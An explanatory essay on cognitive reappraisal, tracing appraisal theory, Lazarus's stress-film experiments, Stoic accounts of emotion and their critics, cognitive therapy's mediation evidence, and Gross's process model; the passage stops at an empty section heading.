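# Cognitive Reappraisal: How Reframing a Situation Changes Emotion

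## Emotion, appraisal and the reappraisal experiment

Cognitive reappraisal is changing how one interprets a situation, or what it means for one's goals, to change the emotion it produces. A student on the night before an exam can remind herself that it is only a test and doesn't measure her value as a human being. Someone else may come to see a bully as pitiable and no longer feel angry. Both examples appear in *Emotion regulation* (2002), a review by the Stanford psychologist James Gross. His process model sorts the ways of managing emotion into five families according to when they act. According to *Emotion Regulation* (McRae and Gross, 2020), much of the research on managing emotion has concentrated on reappraisal, which is generally effective, with important qualifications.

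It is hard to tell whether a person in an experiment has really reappraised, partly because of the nature of emotion.

### Emotion, construal and appraisal

An emotion is a loosely coordinated change in feeling, expression, body and readiness to act. A man who hears footsteps behind him on a dark street feels afraid, his face tightens, his heart speeds up and he gets ready to run. *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) describes such an episode as a feedback process in which a new evaluation of the situation changes the body and behaviour, and these changes can in turn alter the evaluation.

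The parts of an emotion are only loosely linked, so a frightened speaker can sound calm. According to Gross, regulating an emotion can also change how these parts relate to each other, as when the body becomes more aroused but nothing shows outwardly. Researchers who measure only one part therefore have to guess at the others.

Appraisal is the evaluation of a situation against one's goals and resources, and it shapes which emotion arises and how strong it is. Moors and colleagues give the example of a woman who cannot sleep and holds her neighbour responsible. She judges that the situation obstructs something she wants and that another person caused it, and she doesn't know whether she can do anything about it. If one part of this appraisal changes, the emotion should change too. For example, if a storm were keeping her awake, she would have nobody to be angry with.

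Before she can weigh the situation against anything, she has to take it to be something: that the thumping is music, that it comes from next door, that the neighbour knows she can hear it. This is her construal. A guest who means to stay up all night could share every one of those beliefs and feel nothing much, because the noise obstructs no goal of his. Richard Lazarus, the Berkeley psychologist who did more than anyone to establish the idea of appraisal, drew the line in similar terms. For Lazarus (1991), knowledge of what is happening is necessary for an emotion but does not suffice, whereas appraisal is both necessary and sufficient. (Few appraisal theorists go that far about necessity, Moors and colleagues report. Most accept that some emotional changes come about by other routes.)

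Reappraisal can change either how a person construes a situation or the goals they bring to it. *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions* (Lazarus, 1993) gives the example of a person who hears a demeaning remark from a spouse and reinterprets it as the unintended result of illness or trouble at work. This changes the construal and removes the reason for anger. The same person might instead accept that the remark was meant to hurt but change their goals, deciding that a peaceful evening is worth more than winning the exchange.

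Researchers often define reappraisal more narrowly than this. In his 2002 review, Gross defines it as construing a potentially emotional situation in nonemotional terms. That definition suits experiments on calming down but excludes a person who works herself up before a match, although Gross acknowledges in the same review that people also change meanings to magnify an emotion.

### The film experiments

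In the 1950s psychologists mostly thought of stress as engineers do, as a load that produces a strain. Lazarus recalls that his own results did not fit this view, because the same stressful conditions upset some people badly and left others almost untouched. He concluded that a person's motives and thinking came between the event and the reaction. Testing that idea meant holding the event constant while varying only how people interpreted it, which a film makes possible.

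The film his group most famously used is a silent, 17-minute anthropological record of a rite of passage among the Arunta of Australia, in which older men cut the genitals of adolescent boys with a piece of flint. The group first checked that it disturbed viewers more than a film about corn farming in Iowa. During the showings, they recorded viewers' heart rate and skin conductance, which is how easily the skin carries a weak electric current. Conductance rises with sweating, and so with the activity of the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action.

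Speisman and colleagues (1964) then gave the film different soundtracks. One denied the harm and emphasized the benefits of the ceremony, describing a visibly distressed boy as looking forward to its happy conclusion. Another commented on the surgical technique in the tone of a scientific lecture. A third, the trauma track, stressed the pain and the danger. Some viewers saw the film without sound.

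Three decades later, Lazarus wrote that such passages had "powerful effects" on reported distress, heart rate and skin conductance. The 1964 results were patchier. In average skin conductance, the two soothing soundtracks differed reliably only from the trauma track, so it is unclear whether they calmed viewers or the trauma track upset them more. A difference from the silent film appeared only when the researchers compared the groups point by point. Heart rate showed no reliable effect, and viewers' mood and tension ratings after the film showed little. Speisman and colleagues took the skin conductance results as confirmation and attributed the rest to inadequate measures. They may have been right, since a single rating after a 17-minute film is a crude measure. But they could have given the same explanation if heart rate had responded and skin conductance had not.

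Another worry was that any voice talking over a film might relax or distract the viewer, whatever it says. Lazarus and Alfert, also in 1964, addressed this by presenting the denying narrative as an introduction and then running the film in silence. The introduction lowered both bodily and reported signs of stress more than the running commentary did, which is good evidence against distraction by a voice. This is the cleanest result of the series, but Gross points out that the delay between the baseline recording and the film differed across conditions. Readings of this kind drift with time, so the difference in delay could have affected the results.

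Later attempts did not always succeed. Steptoe and Vögele (1986), in *Are stress responses influenced by cognitive appraisal?*, told one group of volunteers to view a distressing film in a detached, analytic way and gave a control group no particular instructions. They found no significant difference between the groups in feelings or bodily reactions. Steptoe and Vögele asked viewers to adopt an attitude, whereas Lazarus and Alfert had given them a story, so the two results can both be true. But the later result counts against any general claim that detached viewing reliably calms people.

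Lazarus and Alfert also found that people whose personality inventory scores indicated a tendency to deny threat reported less disturbance than others, though their bodies showed more stress. A researcher relying only on self-reports would have concluded that they were calmer.

### From soundtracks to instructions

In all the early film studies, the experimenter supplied the new meaning, whereas in ordinary life people have to find another way of seeing things for themselves. Koriat, Melkman and colleagues (1972), who included Lazarus, made this criticism of their own laboratory's work in *The self-control of emotional reactions to a stressful film* and designed a study to address it.

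They showed 115 male students a safety film with three bloody workshop accidents, twice on the first day and once on each of the next two. For the third and fourth showings, one group watched as before. They told the others to become as involved as possible on one day and as detached as possible on the other, in an order that varied between students. The detached viewers could use any method except not paying attention, which was meant to rule out simply looking away. "Reactivity" below is the average rise from a reading 30 seconds before each accident to the highest reading during it. For reported arousal, the students compared the showing with their first, from 1 (much less aroused) to 5 (much more).

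| Measure | Showing | No special instruction | Detachment | Involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate reactivity (beats per minute) | Third | 14.15 | 14.83 | 17.34 |
| | Fourth | 11.92 | 12.49 | 16.15 |
| Skin-conductance reactivity (micromhos) | Third | 2.240 | 4.228 | 4.310 |
| | Fourth | 2.415 | 3.233 | 3.829 |
| Reported arousal (1 to 5) | Third | not comparable | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| | Fourth | not comparable | 1.62 | 2.32 |

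Students who tried to be detached reported feeling considerably less aroused than at the first showing. But their heart rates rose slightly more at the accidents than those of students who were just watching, and their skin conductance rose a good deal more (nearly twice as much at the third showing), though none of these differences was statistically reliable. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have failed, or that the effort of staying detached may itself have aroused the body, but the data don't show which. The reported calm is also weak evidence that the instruction worked, because the questionnaire gave no way to compare it with the feelings of uninstructed viewers, who were also seeing the accidents for the third or fourth time.

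### The picture task

Most laboratories now use a shorter procedure, which keeps the idea of one stimulus under two instructions and replaces the film with a series of photographs. Details vary, but a typical version runs like this:

1. The experimenter explains reappraisal, and the participant practises it on a few pictures, often aloud so that the experimenter can correct her.
2. A cue on the screen gives the instruction for the coming trial. "Look" means that she should respond naturally. "Reappraise" means that she should think about the picture in a way that makes it less upsetting.
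3. An unpleasant picture appears for several seconds. Suppose that it shows people crying outside a church. On a "look" trial she will probably take it for a funeral. On a "reappraise" trial she might imagine that the people have just come out of a wedding and are weeping for joy.
4. The picture disappears, and she rates how bad she feels, say from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very).
5. The sequence repeats over many pictures. The experimenter balances the pictures across the two instructions, so that the worst ones don't pile up under either.

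Researchers measure success by subtracting the average rating on "reappraise" trials from the average on "look" trials. If a participant averages 3.8 when she looks and 2.6 when she reappraises (invented figures), her score is 1.2. Many versions add neutral pictures to show how much bad feeling there was to reduce. If she rates those at 1.4, the unpleasant pictures added 2.4 points of bad feeling, and reappraisal removed half of it.

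Imagining the scene as a wedding changes her construal of it. She still cares whether strangers suffer, but nobody is suffering in the scene she now imagines. She does not need to believe that the photograph really shows a wedding, unlike the person with the irritable spouse, whose new interpretation may well be true.

### Instruction, ability and habit

Results from this task often turn into general statements about "people who reappraise", and three separate things can hide under that phrase.

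In a reappraisal experiment, researchers instruct participants to reappraise on some trials. If emotional responses are weaker on average in those trials, the result shows how the instruction affects the group, but not yet what people do in daily life.

A person's ability to reappraise is usually estimated by the difference between their emotion ratings on "look" trials and on reappraisal trials. But as Gross notes, participants who are not told to regulate their emotions remain free to do so. He concludes that any difference between groups is therefore a conservative estimate. For individuals, however, this can make the score misleading. Someone who habitually reappraises without thinking about it may also do so on the "look" trials, start from a low rating, and get a poor score despite being good at reappraisal.

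Habitual reappraisal means reappraising often, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires about how people typically handle their emotions. McRae and Gross treat success and frequency as separate outcomes, and also distinguish instructed from spontaneous use. A person may be good at reappraisal but seldom try it, or try it constantly with little effect. If habitual reappraisers are happier, that does not show that teaching the skill would make others happier, since people with milder troubles may find reappraisal easier to keep up.

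### What a lower rating leaves open

Suppose the participant rates the church picture 2 after being told to reappraise it, when she would otherwise have rated it 4. She may have reappraised the scene by imagining the wedding. She may instead have distracted herself by studying the stonework of the church, which leaves the meaning of the scene unchanged. She may have concentrated on keeping her face still and mistaken her composure for calm. Or the lower rating may be a demand effect, in which she feels as bad as before but gives the number she knows the experimenter hopes to see.

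What would help is a signature: a measurable pattern that is expected if reappraisal occurred and less expected if something else did. The second half of the definition does the work. In terms of probability, the strength of a piece of evidence depends on the ratio

P(pattern | reappraisal) / P(pattern | the alternative).

A participant is likely to give a lower rating if she reappraised, but about as likely to if she was distracted or trying to please the experimenter. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the lower rating barely favours one explanation over another. A larger drop doesn't change this, and neither does a larger sample, which only makes it more certain that ratings fell.

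Adding a bodily measure doesn't necessarily solve the problem. We would also expect a participant's heart to slow if they had stopped attending to the picture. And since the parts of an emotion are only loosely coordinated, other parts may change even if the heart doesn't slow. The detached students of 1972 may have failed to reappraise and reported a calm they did not feel, or they may have reappraised successfully, but with an effort that kept their hearts beating hard.

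## The Stoic and cognitive-therapy claim that beliefs produce emotions

Lazarus concluded that a person's thinking comes between an event and the reaction to it. The Stoics had made a stronger claim, that people grieve or rage because of what they judge to be true. Zeno of Citium founded their school in Athens around 300 BC, and it lasted about five centuries. Chrysippus, who led the school in the third century BC and gave it its standard doctrine of emotion, said that the emotion is the judgement. Albert Ellis and Aaron Beck, the Americans who founded the main cognitive therapies, adopted a milder version, in which beliefs cause emotions, so a patient who changes a belief should feel different.

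That prediction would fail if a feeling changed while the belief stayed the same, or if the belief changed and the feeling didn't. Ancient critics gave examples of both.

### Impression, assent and impulse

The Stoic account starts with an impression, which is how things seem to someone before she decides whether they are that way. She may then assent to the impression, accepting it as true. The right kind of assent produces an impulse to act.

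Seneca traces anger through these stages in *To Novatus on Anger*, written in Rome in the first century AD. Suppose a man hears that a colleague mocked him in front of the whole office.

1. He has the impression that the colleague has wronged him.
2. The impression gives him a jolt. His face reddens and his chest tightens. Seneca compares this to shivering under cold water, or blinking when someone pokes fingers towards the eyes. Reason cannot prevent it, though practice may weaken it.
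3. He assents. He accepts that he has suffered a wrong and that it is right to pay the colleague back.
4. If the anger runs on, he wants revenge whether or not it is right, and reason no longer has any hold on him.

Seneca calls the jolt in step 2 a first movement, and he insists that it is not yet an emotion. The bravest soldier turns pale as he puts on his armour, and an eloquent speaker's hands stiffen before he begins. A theatre audience frowns at a shipwreck that everybody knows to be a stage effect. None of these people has assented to anything, so for Seneca none of them is afraid or sad. (He is less consistent about where anger starts. He applies the word to any impulse that has approved the impression of a wrong, but a few lines earlier he had kept it for the kind that sweeps reason away.)

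Richard Sorabji, a historian of ancient philosophy, explains the distinction's practical use in *Seneca's Defence: First Movements as Answering Posidonius*, a chapter in the Gifford Archives. Someone whose knees are knocking can tell himself that this is only a shock and that he isn't frightened yet, which gives him a moment to question the impression. Sorabji adds that this won't help if he goes on thinking that something terrible is about to happen.

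### Chrysippus's two judgements

Chrysippus's books on emotion are lost, so scholars reconstruct his doctrine from quotations and summaries by later writers, several of them hostile to it. According to Sorabji's reconstruction in *The Emotions as Value Judgements in Chrysippus*, every emotion consists of two judgements, one about the situation and one about how to react. The Stoics sorted all emotions into four categories.

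| Emotion | Judgement about the situation | Judgement about the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Something bad is present | It is appropriate to feel a sinking |
| Pleasure | Something good is present | It is appropriate to feel an expansion |
| Fear | Something bad is coming | It is appropriate to avoid it |
| Appetite | Something good is coming | It is appropriate to reach for it |

The sinking and the expansion are sensations in the chest, which the Stoics thought were literal movements of a physical soul. They classed more specific emotions under broader ones. Pity is distress at another person's misfortune, and anger is an appetite for revenge, which the angry person believes is good.

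The first judgement is close to what psychologists now call an appraisal. A widow, for example, may judge that her husband's death is a terrible thing. Her second judgement is that it is right for her to be crushed by it, perhaps that she owes it to him. Chrysippus thought that anyone who wanted to console her should work on the second judgement. His predecessor Cleanthes had worked on the first, trying to persuade mourners that nothing bad had happened. Cicero objects in *Tusculan Disputations* that only a perfectly wise person could believe this, and such a person needs no consoling.

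Cicero's second complaint against Cleanthes concerns Alcibiades, a young aristocrat who wept and begged for help when Socrates convinced him that he was no better a man than a porter. Stoics count a lack of virtue as the one bad thing, so Cleanthes could not tell Alcibiades that he was mistaken about his situation. Chrysippus could agree with Alcibiades about the situation and still deny that misery was the right response, since working on his character would have been a better one.

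Cicero also collects evidence that people grieve because they think they should. Mourners who catch themselves being cheerful go back to lamenting and scold themselves for the lapse. Parents hit their children for playing after a death in the family. When Pompey was killed, his friends urged on the rowers to get away and began to mourn only when they reached Tyre. Quintus Maximus, who thought grief unbecoming in a man, stayed calm as he buried a son who had been consul.

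The last two cases are weaker than Cicero supposes. People rowing for their lives are concentrating on the rowing, so distraction explains the delay as well as a change of judgement does. And a man who thinks grief disgraceful has good reason to hide it, so the calm face that Cicero offers as proof would look the same whether Maximus felt no grief or suppressed a great deal of it.

### The argument in steps

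The Stoic argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A situation affects someone's emotions only through the impression she has of it.
2. The impression alone produces a first movement at most.
3. To have an emotion is to assent to two things: that something good or bad is at hand, and that it is appropriate to react.
4. People can withhold their assent or take it back.
5. So a person who gives up either judgement will no longer have the emotion.

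The Stoics also held, as part of their ethics, that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. On this view death and poverty are not evils, so the Stoics could argue that almost every ordinary grief or fear contains a false judgement. The five steps don't depend on this premise. According to Sorabji, Chrysippus offered his therapy even to people who did not share his ethics.

The best-known support for the first step comes from *The Handbook* of Epictetus, a Stoic teacher of the generation after Seneca. He wrote that people are disturbed "not by things, but by the views which they take of things." If death were terrible in itself, he argues, Socrates would have found it terrible, and Socrates did not. Socrates's calm is enough to show that the prospect of death doesn't by itself produce terror. But it doesn't show that his opinions made the difference, because he may also have differed from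 other people in temperament or training. Lazarus couldn't show that opinions made the difference either before he ran his film experiments.

The third step matters most, and the Stoics disagreed about it. Zeno seems to have held that distress is the sinking itself and that a judgement causes it, which leaves open that something else might cause it too. Chrysippus ruled this out by saying that the emotion is the judgement, so nothing that happened without the judgement would count as distress. Therapists need only the claim that judgements cause emotions, and they can accept exceptions to it.

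The Stoics had exercises for the fourth step. In *Meditations* 6.13, part of a notebook he kept for himself in the second century, the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius practises on luxuries. He tells himself that the roast in front of him is the dead body of a pig, that the famous Falernian wine is a little grape juice, and that his purple robe is sheep's wool dyed with shellfish blood. He recommends doing this with anything that seems to deserve admiration, to strip off the words that exalt it.

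This is a change of construal aimed at reducing desire, whereas most laboratory reappraisal aims to reduce distress. Marcus thought such descriptions reach the things themselves. They are true, but his description of Falernian leaves out that the wine was rare and that people enjoyed drinking it. There are usually several accurate descriptions of a thing, so a person can't choose which to dwell on by accuracy alone.

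### Grief that fades while the judgement stays

Posidonius, a Stoic of the first century BC, thought Chrysippus was wrong about emotion. His objections survive because the physician Galen, who agreed with them, wrote them down. He argued that a man whose brother died ten years ago still thinks the death was terrible, and may hold every opinion he held at the funeral, but no longer feels what he felt then. If grief were a judgement, or if the judgement were enough to produce it, he should still be grieving.

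Chrysippus had anticipated this. In a passage that Galen quotes, he allows that the belief in a present evil may remain over time while the sinking and the impulse towards it ease. Sorabji, in *Posidonius: Judgements Insufficient for Emotion*, takes this to mean that the man still thinks the death is bad but has lost the second judgement, that it calls for this sinking.

Other Stoics said that the judgement has to be fresh, which it could be even years after the event. Artemisia, who built the Mausoleum at Halicarnassus for her dead husband, mourned him for the rest of her life, and Cicero says that her opinion stayed fresh throughout. Posidonius replied that the word "fresh" explains nothing, and he was right, since it only labels the judgements that still hurt. Cicero's explanation is that recent misfortunes look bigger, and with time and reflection people find that they are smaller than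 they had seemed. If so, the first judgement has changed after all, from "this is unbearable" to "this is bad," and the case no longer counts against Chrysippus.

Posidonius thought that grief fades because it wears itself out, even though the mourner's opinions stay the same. He borrowed Plato's picture of reason as a driver with two unruly horses, and compared grief to a young horse that a trainer lets run until it is tired before taking up the reins. Sorabji suggests that attention may also be involved, since an exhausted mourner may keep all his judgements but be too weary to think about them.

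Choosing between these accounts requires a way to find out what the man judges without relying on how sad he is. Otherwise, whenever grief fades, Chrysippus can say that the second judgement must have lapsed too. The obvious way is to ask him, but one of Cicero's own examples is awkward for the Stoics. The mourner who scolds herself for a cheerful moment evidently thinks she ought to be grieving, and for that moment she isn't. Chrysippus could reply that the judgement lapsed and then returned. But many people feel guilty for months because they have stopped missing someone, and it is hard to deny that they think, all that time, that they should still miss that person.

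A modern appraisal theorist has a better reply, because an appraisal depends on the man's goals as well as on whether he judges the event good or bad. Ten years on, he can still think his brother's death as terrible as ever, but he no longer plans his weekends around his brother or reaches for the phone to call him. The loss obstructs much less of what he is now trying to do, so his appraisal has changed even though he still thinks the death was terrible. This reply preserves the link between appraisal and emotion, but it also means that a single statement of belief is a poor guide to the appraisal behind it.

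### Fear of flying

Posidonius also pointed out that people can accept that something bad is coming and feel nothing until they picture it. *Emotion and Peace of Mind*, a public lecture (Sorabji, 2000), gives the example of a newspaper report that thousands have drowned in floods in Bangladesh. Readers judge that this is very bad and that someone ought to act, but most finish their breakfast without becoming upset.

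Many people with a fear of flying believe that flying is safe and that avoiding it would be silly, but they are still terrified because they vividly picture danger. In *Posidonius: Judgements Not Necessary for Emotion*, Sorabji discusses this case and concludes that emotion doesn't require the judgements Chrysippus described, because a mere impression can take their place. Emotions can also outlast a judgement for a while. Someone may be furious with a person who embarrassed him, realize that this person is blameless, and stay angry until what happened no longer looks like an offence.

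Seneca would answer that the passenger isn't afraid. Her racing heart and sweating hands are first movements, and she hasn't assented to anything. Sorabji argues that the doctrine of first movements served partly to answer such objections. Posidonius had listed animals, people stirred by wordless music and people who weep against their will as cases of emotion without judgement, and Seneca classes all three as something less than emotion. The Greek writer Plutarch mocked the Stoics for talking about "bites" instead of distress when they were caught trembling and in tears.

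Plutarch has a point, because no case could count against the theory if the Stoics give another name to every fear that lacks a judgement. Seneca's answer is more convincing for the jolt at a sudden bang than for a woman who grips the armrest throughout a three-hour flight. It fails if she decides to take the train instead. Seneca thinks avoidance requires assent, so he would have to say that she does, after all, believe that flying is dangerous.

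That may be true of some passengers. Chrysippus explained unwilled tears by conflicting impressions, and a passenger may likewise waver, trusting the plane until the engine note changes. We could easily check by asking her both at the gate and in the air. Sorabji accepts that people waver like this, but thinks that some are afraid even while their judgement holds steady.

Another possibility is that "flying is safe" is the wrong belief to ask about. Sorabji says that people who fear heights may not think a fall is at all likely, and that they are thinking about how awful it would be. Similarly, the passenger may correctly believe that a crash is extremely improbable and also judge that it would be the most horrible way to die. That value judgement fits her fear, and nobody has argued her out of it.

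Philosophers still disagree about how much of the Stoic theory to keep. Nussbaum, in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, defends a modified version in which emotions are judgements that give great importance to people and things outside one's control. Wringe (2011), in *Posidonius on Emotions and Non-Conceptual Content*, finds more promise in Posidonius, a critic of the theory, and reads him as holding that at least some emotions represent the world on two levels. Such a theory allows the two levels to conflict in an airline passenger. It also implies that evidence about air safety might change what she says without reducing her fear much.

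### Ellis and Beck

Both founders of the cognitive therapies openly credited the Stoics with the central idea, in passages collected by Robertson and Codd (2019) in *Stoic Philosophy as a Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy*. Ellis had read Epictetus, Seneca and Marcus Aurelius in his youth, before he trained as a therapist. In his 1962 book on what became rational emotive behaviour therapy, he argued that people's irrational beliefs about events cause most of their emotional disturbance. He wrote that this principle was "originally discovered and stated by the ancient Stoic philosophers," and quoted the line from Epictetus, which he also taught to many of his clients at the start of treatment.

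Beck opened his first book on cognitive therapy, in 1976, by tracing its philosophical basis to the Stoics. He and three colleagues repeated the claim in their 1979 manual for treating depression. Robertson and Codd notice that Ellis and the 1979 manual both list Cicero as a Stoic, although he belonged to a different school. They see this shared mistake as a small clue to how the idea spread.

The Swiss psychiatrist Paul Dubois had made the connection before them, using Socratic questioning and Stoic advice with his patients at the beginning of the twentieth century. Ellis did not know Dubois's work when he started.

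Ellis and Beck dropped the Stoic doctrine that only virtue is good, and they made little of the distinction between what is up to us and what isn't, which Epictetus puts first. Robertson and Codd regret this, but it was probably a scientific advantage, because it left a causal claim that clinicians could test: certain beliefs keep people depressed or anxious, and changing those beliefs should relieve their symptoms.

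### One thought record

Beck's method of changing beliefs is cognitive restructuring, in which patient and therapist identify a distressing thought, examine it and revise it. The thought is often what Beck called an automatic thought, a quick, unprompted judgment that people seldom notice making. Patients practise on a form called a thought record. The example below is an invented record by a woman named Ruth, with all ratings from 0 to 100.

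| Step | Ruth's entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | On Friday I texted Dana to ask if she wanted to meet. It is Sunday evening and she hasn't answered. |
| Automatic thought | "She's tired of me." Belief: 80 |
| Emotions | Sad: 75. Anxious: 60 |
| Evidence for the thought | She usually answers within a day. She has been online since Friday. |
| Evidence against it | In March she took four days to answer and then invited me to her birthday. The last two times we met, it was her idea. Her mother is ill. |
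| Another explanation | "She saw it at a bad moment and forgot." Belief: 65 |
| Ratings afterwards | "She's tired of me": 35. Sad: 45. Anxious: 35 |

Ruth's belief in the original thought has fallen by 45 points and her sadness by 30. She still wants Dana's friendship as much as before, but she has changed her construal of the silence and no longer sees it as the end of the friendship. A therapist would probably suggest that she now ring Dana, since that would test the thought far better than more reasoning on paper.

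Ellis would instead have asked her why it would be unbearable if Dana really were tired of her. He wanted clients to give up the demand that things must go their way, so that a loss would make them sad but not devastated. This approach is closer to Chrysippus's because it can work even when the unwelcome thought is true.

The record is useful to Ruth, but it is weak evidence that the new belief made her feel better. The lower ratings could be a demand effect, since her therapist was going to read the sheet. She had also spent 15 minutes writing, which might be calming in itself. Or she may have started to feel a little better first, and then found the gloomy thought less convincing.

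### What counts as success

Suppose that Ruth rings, and Dana tells her that she doesn't want to see her any more.

For a Stoic, the therapy has not yet started. The aim is a true judgement about what is good and bad, and in the Stoic view losing a friend is a misfortune that doesn't touch anything of the highest value. A comforting mistake about Dana's motives would have been a failure, however much better Ruth felt. Nor did the Stoics want her to feel nothing. Robertson and Codd stress that their goal was to replace unhealthy emotions with healthy ones, such as joy and goodwill, and they contrast this with the stiff upper lip that the word "stoicism" now suggests. (Ancient therapy as a whole was less strict about truth. Sorabji mentions the advice to think of a dead son as merely away.)

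For Beck, the phone call has shown that Ruth's automatic thought was right. The therapist would now turn to what Ruth concludes from it, for example that nobody will ever like her, and test that conclusion in the same way. The exercise is meant to make Ruth feel better, but her new belief has to fit the evidence, because a belief that cheers her up won't help if the next phone call disproves it.

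Laboratory reappraisal requires much less. In an experiment, Ruth could imagine that Dana had dropped her phone in a lake, and the trial would count as a success if Ruth's rating went down. That makes the experiments easy to run, but they don't directly test what Beck or the Stoics claimed, because a person can feel better after imagining something without changing any belief.

### Whether changed beliefs cause recovery

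Cognitive therapy helps many depressed and anxious people. It doesn't follow that it helps them by changing their beliefs. The stronger claim is one of mediation: the therapy changes the belief, and the change in belief then reduces the symptoms. Researchers usually estimate it with two equations, where T is the treatment a patient gets (1 for therapy, 0 for the comparison), B is the strength of her negative beliefs, S is her symptom score, and e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else:

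B = i₁ + aT + e₁

S = i₂ + c′T + bB + e₂

The product a × b is the part of the treatment's effect that goes through belief, and c′ is the rest. Suppose that therapy lowers the belief score by 20 points more than the comparison does, and that among patients in the same treatment each point of belief goes with 0.3 points of symptoms. The path through belief then accounts for a drop of 6 points. If patients in therapy improved by 10 points more in all, 6 of the 10 went through belief. (These figures are invented.)

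The calculation is valid only if beliefs change before symptoms do and nothing else drives both changes. Checking the order requires measuring both several times during treatment. Random assignment makes the estimate of *a*, the effect of therapy on beliefs, trustworthy because chance decided who got the therapy. It doesn't do the same for *b*, the effect of beliefs on symptoms, because nobody randomly assigned patients to change their beliefs. Patients whose beliefs changed may also have slept better or liked their therapist more.

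In *A Component Analysis of Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment for Depression*, Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to Beck's full cognitive therapy or one of two partial versions. One group received only behavioural activation, in which patients plan and carry out rewarding activities and therapists do not try to change their thoughts. A second group also learned to question automatic thoughts. The third received the full therapy, which added work on the deeper beliefs that Beck thought lay behind those thoughts. The same four experienced cognitive therapists delivered all three treatments, and they expected the full version to work best.

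The trial gave no evidence that the full treatment was better than either of the shorter ones, at the end of therapy or six months later. With about 50 patients in each group, the study could reliably have detected only a difference of more than half a standard deviation, so it might have missed a modest benefit. A much larger British trial makes that explanation less plausible. Richards, Ekers and colleagues (2016), in *Cost and Outcome of Behavioural Activation versus Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression*, randomized 440 adults. Junior mental health workers gave the behavioural activation, and professional psychotherapists gave the cognitive behavioural therapy. A year later the average depression score was 8.4 out of 27 in both groups.

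Critics from the behavioural side argued that disputing patients' beliefs seems unnecessary if they recover just as well without it. Longmore and Worrell (2007), in *Do We Need to Challenge Thoughts in Cognitive Behavior Therapy?*, reviewed studies that tested the components of this therapy separately and found little evidence that challenging thoughts added any benefit.

Hofmann (2008) answered them in *Common Misconceptions About Cognitive Mediation of Treatment Change*, mainly by distinguishing the technique a therapist uses from the mechanism that produces change. Someone who believes that she can't enjoy anything, and who goes swimming as homework and enjoys it, has good evidence against that belief, although no therapist argued with her. The 1996 trial fits this reading well, because behavioural activation changed patients' negative thinking as much as the full cognitive therapy did.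 The result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that therapists must challenge thoughts directly, but much weaker evidence against the claim that patients recover because their beliefs change.

However, if any successful treatment can change beliefs by some route, as Hofmann's defence implies, then finding that beliefs changed no longer favours the cognitive account over its rivals. Favouring it would require evidence about timing.

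Tang and DeRubeis (1999) looked for that evidence in *Sudden Gains and Critical Sessions in Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression*. They noticed that many patients improve suddenly between two sessions. The average jump was 11 points on the Beck Depression Inventory, a 63-point questionnaire, and made up about half of these patients' total improvement. They then had raters examine recordings of the session just before the jump and, for comparison, an earlier session with the same patient. Patients had changed their minds about something substantial in many of the sessions before a jump but in few of the earlier ones.

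This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the change of mind came first and each patient served as her own control. Still, a patient whose mood had begun to improve before the session might have been more ready to change her mind during it. Vittengl, Clark and Jarrett (2005), in *Validity of Sudden Gains in Acute Phase Treatment of Depression*, also found sudden gains among patients taking placebo pills, so something other than cognitive therapy must cause some of these gains, though the therapy may cause others.

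The study closest to laboratory reappraisal is *Cognitive Reappraisal Self-Efficacy Mediates the Effects of Individual Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy* (2012), by Goldin, Ziv and colleagues, including Gross. They randomly assigned 75 adults with social anxiety disorder to either 16 sessions of individual therapy or a waiting list. Patients in therapy became more confident that they could reappraise, and this increase statistically accounted for part of their greater reduction in social anxiety. But confidence in reappraising isn't the same as reappraising, and people who feel less anxious for any reason will probably feel more capable as well. The comparison with a waiting list also can't separate the effects of cognitive therapy from those of spending 16 hours with an attentive professional.

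Cristea and colleagues (2015) pooled 26 trials with about 2,000 patients in *The Effects of Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Adult Depression on Dysfunctional Thinking*. Compared with control groups, the therapy reduced dysfunctional thinking by about half a standard deviation, and trials with larger effects on thinking also had larger effects on depression. But cognitive therapy did not reliably change thinking more than other psychotherapies did. One would expect this result equally if every effective therapy works by changing beliefs or if gloomy beliefs are a symptom of depression and fade as it lifts. Posidonius similarly thought that a mourner's reason regains control once the passions tire.

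## Gross's process model of emotion regulation

People who fill in a thought record, as Ruth did, have usually been upset for some time. Gross's process model, which he published in 1998, implies that they would do better to start sooner. The model treats an emotion as a sequence of steps. Gross used it to predict that reappraisal, which acts early in the sequence, should change people's feelings at a lower cost than suppression, which acts late. (Suppression means holding back the outward expression of an emotion that is already under way, for example by keeping a straight face.)

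### Five ways to intervene

The sequence has four steps. A person is in a situation, attends to some part of it, appraises that part, and responds with feelings, behaviour and bodily changes. She can intervene at each step. At the first, she can either choose a different situation or change the one she is in, so there are five families of strategy in total. The table applies them to a student with an exam the next morning, mostly using examples from Gross.

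| Family | What it changes | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Which situation she is in | Has dinner with a friend who makes her laugh, and skips the last-minute study session with other nervous students |
| Situation modification | The situation itself | Tells her friend, who has asked if she is ready, that she would rather talk about something else |
| Attentional deployment | Which part of the situation she attends to | Counts the ceiling tiles when he goes on about the exam anyway |
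| Cognitive change | What that part means to her | Reminds herself that it is only a test |
| Response modulation | Her feelings, behaviour or bodily reactions once they have begun | Hides her embarrassment after failing |

Reappraisal is a kind of cognitive change, distraction a kind of attentional deployment, and suppression a kind of response modulation. Gross calls situation selection, situation modification, attentional deployment, and cognitive change antecedent-focused because people use them before the emotional response has fully developed. He calls response modulation response-focused.

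The families in Gross's model include many more strategies than the three researchers usually compare. Attentional deployment includes brooding on a problem as well as counting tiles. Response modulation covers both suppression and taking a beta blocker to slow a pounding heart, so a poor result for suppression would not show that every late strategy works badly.

In *Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life*, Gross, Richards and John asked 91 young adults to describe a recent time when they had tried to alter their emotions. One was a lifeguard who had fallen into the pool fully clothed and decided to laugh about it. Attentional deployment appeared in 39 per cent of the episodes, cognitive change in 33 per cent and response modulation in 53 per cent. The total exceeds 100 per cent, so some episodes must have involved more than one family. Situation selection and situation modification came up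 only once each. The wording of the question may explain this, since someone who picks dinner over a study session may not think of it as trying to alter an emotion.

### The argument from timing

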